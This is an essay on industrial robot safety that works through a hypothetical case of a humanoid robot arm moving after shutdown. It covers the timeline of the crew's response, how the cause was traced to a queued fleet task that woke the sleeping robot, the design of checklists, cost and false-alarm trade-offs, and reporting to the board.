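Suppose a warehouse is scrapping a 70 kg, 1.7-metre battery-powered humanoid. The robot hangs from a hoist. An engineer has cancelled its current task but forgotten to block its wireless connection. A technician holds down the power button, the screen goes dark and the limbs go slack. At 10:00 a second person confirms the shutdown. The battery is still connected, so the robot is not isolated. At 10:04 the technician reaches for the battery connector, and the robot's right arm swings up past the technician's face.

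| Time | What people do |
|---|---|
| 10:04 | The technician backs away. The second person, 3 metres from the robot, presses a separate hardware stop that cuts the motor power, and the arm drops. |
| 10:05 | The crew moves everyone at least 3 metres back. The second person keeps the stop engaged, and nobody presses the power button again. |
| 10:07 | The engineer blocks the robot's network connection, revokes its credentials and notes the time. |
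| 10:10 | The technician calls the safety manager, who repeats back that the robot moved after a confirmed shutdown, nobody is hurt and the battery is connected. |
| 10:15 | The crew photographs the scene from a distance. Each person writes down what they saw before discussing it. |
| 10:35 | The safety manager arrives and approves one approach to the robot, from behind, with the stop still engaged. |
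| 10:40 | The technician unplugs the battery and locks the connector. The second person checks it. |
| 10:50 | The safety manager calls the accountable executive, who suspends close work on every robot with the same software. |

The decision to approach at 10:35 is the hardest, because somebody has to go near a robot that could still move. Waiting for the battery to run down would take too long. A 48-volt, 20-ampere-hour battery holds 960 watt-hours, enough for 19 hours at a standby load of 50 watts or four days at 10 watts. The crew also couldn't be sure when it was empty. A battery disconnect that someone could pull from outside the robot's reach would avoid the problem, so the purchase contract should require one.

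Unplugging the battery also erases anything in the computer's working memory. The safety manager accepts this loss because protecting people comes before preserving evidence.

During that hour, nobody knows whether the robot moved because a caught limb sprang free, an ordinary command activated it or its AI controller resumed a task. The crew doesn't need to know yet, because keeping away, cutting motor power, blocking the network and isolating the battery deal with all three causes.

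No US reporting deadline applies, since nobody was injured. The executive informs the committee chair that afternoon, and the safety manager warns the manufacturer.

On day 2, an engineer who had no part in the job copies the robot's storage drive and computes a checksum for the copy. The safety manager interviews the crew separately. On day 3, the logs show that the motor current rose before the arm moved, which makes a falling limb or a spring an unlikely cause. They also show that the fleet software had queued a "return to charger" task at 9:52. The power button had only put the robot to sleep, its radio had stayed on, and the queued task woke it at 10:04.

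Even if the engineer forgot a step, the checklist allowed the technician to begin the shutdown with the network still connected. The screen was dark whether the robot was asleep or off, and the second person's check could not distinguish the two. Disciplining the engineer would not fix these problems. The company should change the checklist, and the manufacturer should change the button or the display.

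On day 6, engineers hang a second robot from the hoist, keep everyone out of reach and send it queued tasks at random points during shutdown. The fault recurs until they block the network before starting the shutdown. On day 8, the safety manager lets the crew finish dismantling the first robot, which is isolated and so doesn't have to be restarted.

The rest of the fleet returns to normal work in stages. Eide and Holt propose a period in which a person confirms each important action, then a supervised trial, then an audit of the cause and the correction. They also want every confirmed failure to become a compulsory test in later approvals. They argue for a clear route back to work because operators who expect a permanent suspension have a reason to hide faults. On day 30, the board committee asks whether every site has the new checklist and whether the manufacturer has warned its other customers.

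If the cause of the movement had not been clear from the logs, the crew could still have dismantled the isolated robot, but the executive would have faced a harder choice about the others. In that case the suspension should not expire automatically, because time doesn't make an unexplained movement safe. The executive should record the decision and its reasons, and tell the committee if the decision goes against the safety head's advice.

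### Cost, false alarms and busy directors

SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals, notes that people commonly object to full isolation because cutting the power can make a machine lose its calibration. This is a real problem during a repair, but it hardly matters for a robot about to be scrapped.

The second person costs more, at $480 for eight hours if we assume $60 an hour. The Fremont technician claims $1 million in medical costs so far, so adding a second person would break even if it prevented one such injury in about 2,000 retirements. Nobody knows how often these injuries happen or how many a second person would prevent, so this is only a break-even rate, though a low one.

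Suspending a fleet is likely to cost far more than either, and managers will press for an early restart. The executive can reduce the cost by suspending only robots that run the same software and do the same kind of work. In the warehouse, the other humanoids could keep working behind their barriers as long as nobody had to go near one after an unverified shutdown.

False alarms are a more serious objection because needless stops can themselves be dangerous. In a manufacturing demonstration described in the University of York's *2.6 Handling change during operation*, the most dangerous situations arose during and after the robot's emergency states. Overly cautious safety rules triggered most of those states after harmless entries into the shared workspace.

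Even a fairly accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when real faults are rare. Suppose one check in 1,000 coincides with a real fault, and the monitor catches 95% of faults but also raises an alarm in 1% of the other checks. The share of alarms that are real is:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

A crew that finds nothing wrong ten times out of eleven will soon stop taking the alarm seriously. Eide and Holt suggest responding to unreliable alarms with less disruptive measures, such as closer monitoring or a lower speed, and reserving immediate stops for events such as a collision. This approach should apply only to automatic alarms. A technician who stops a job should never have to prove afterwards that the danger was real, or people will hesitate the next time.

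Directors can get overloaded in the same way. The proposed ladder sends only four kinds of event to the committee chair within a day, and the rest can wait for the quarterly report. The urgent notice should fit on one page and cover what happened, who may still be at risk, what the company has stopped and what it doesn't yet know. If the chair receives one every week, the committee should find out whether the robots are unusually dangerous or the triggers are too broad.

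The crew's version of the procedure should be just as short. Crews are more likely to use a card at the machine showing the stop, the safe distance and two telephone numbers than a laborious plan like the one Cruise's employees reportedly abandoned.
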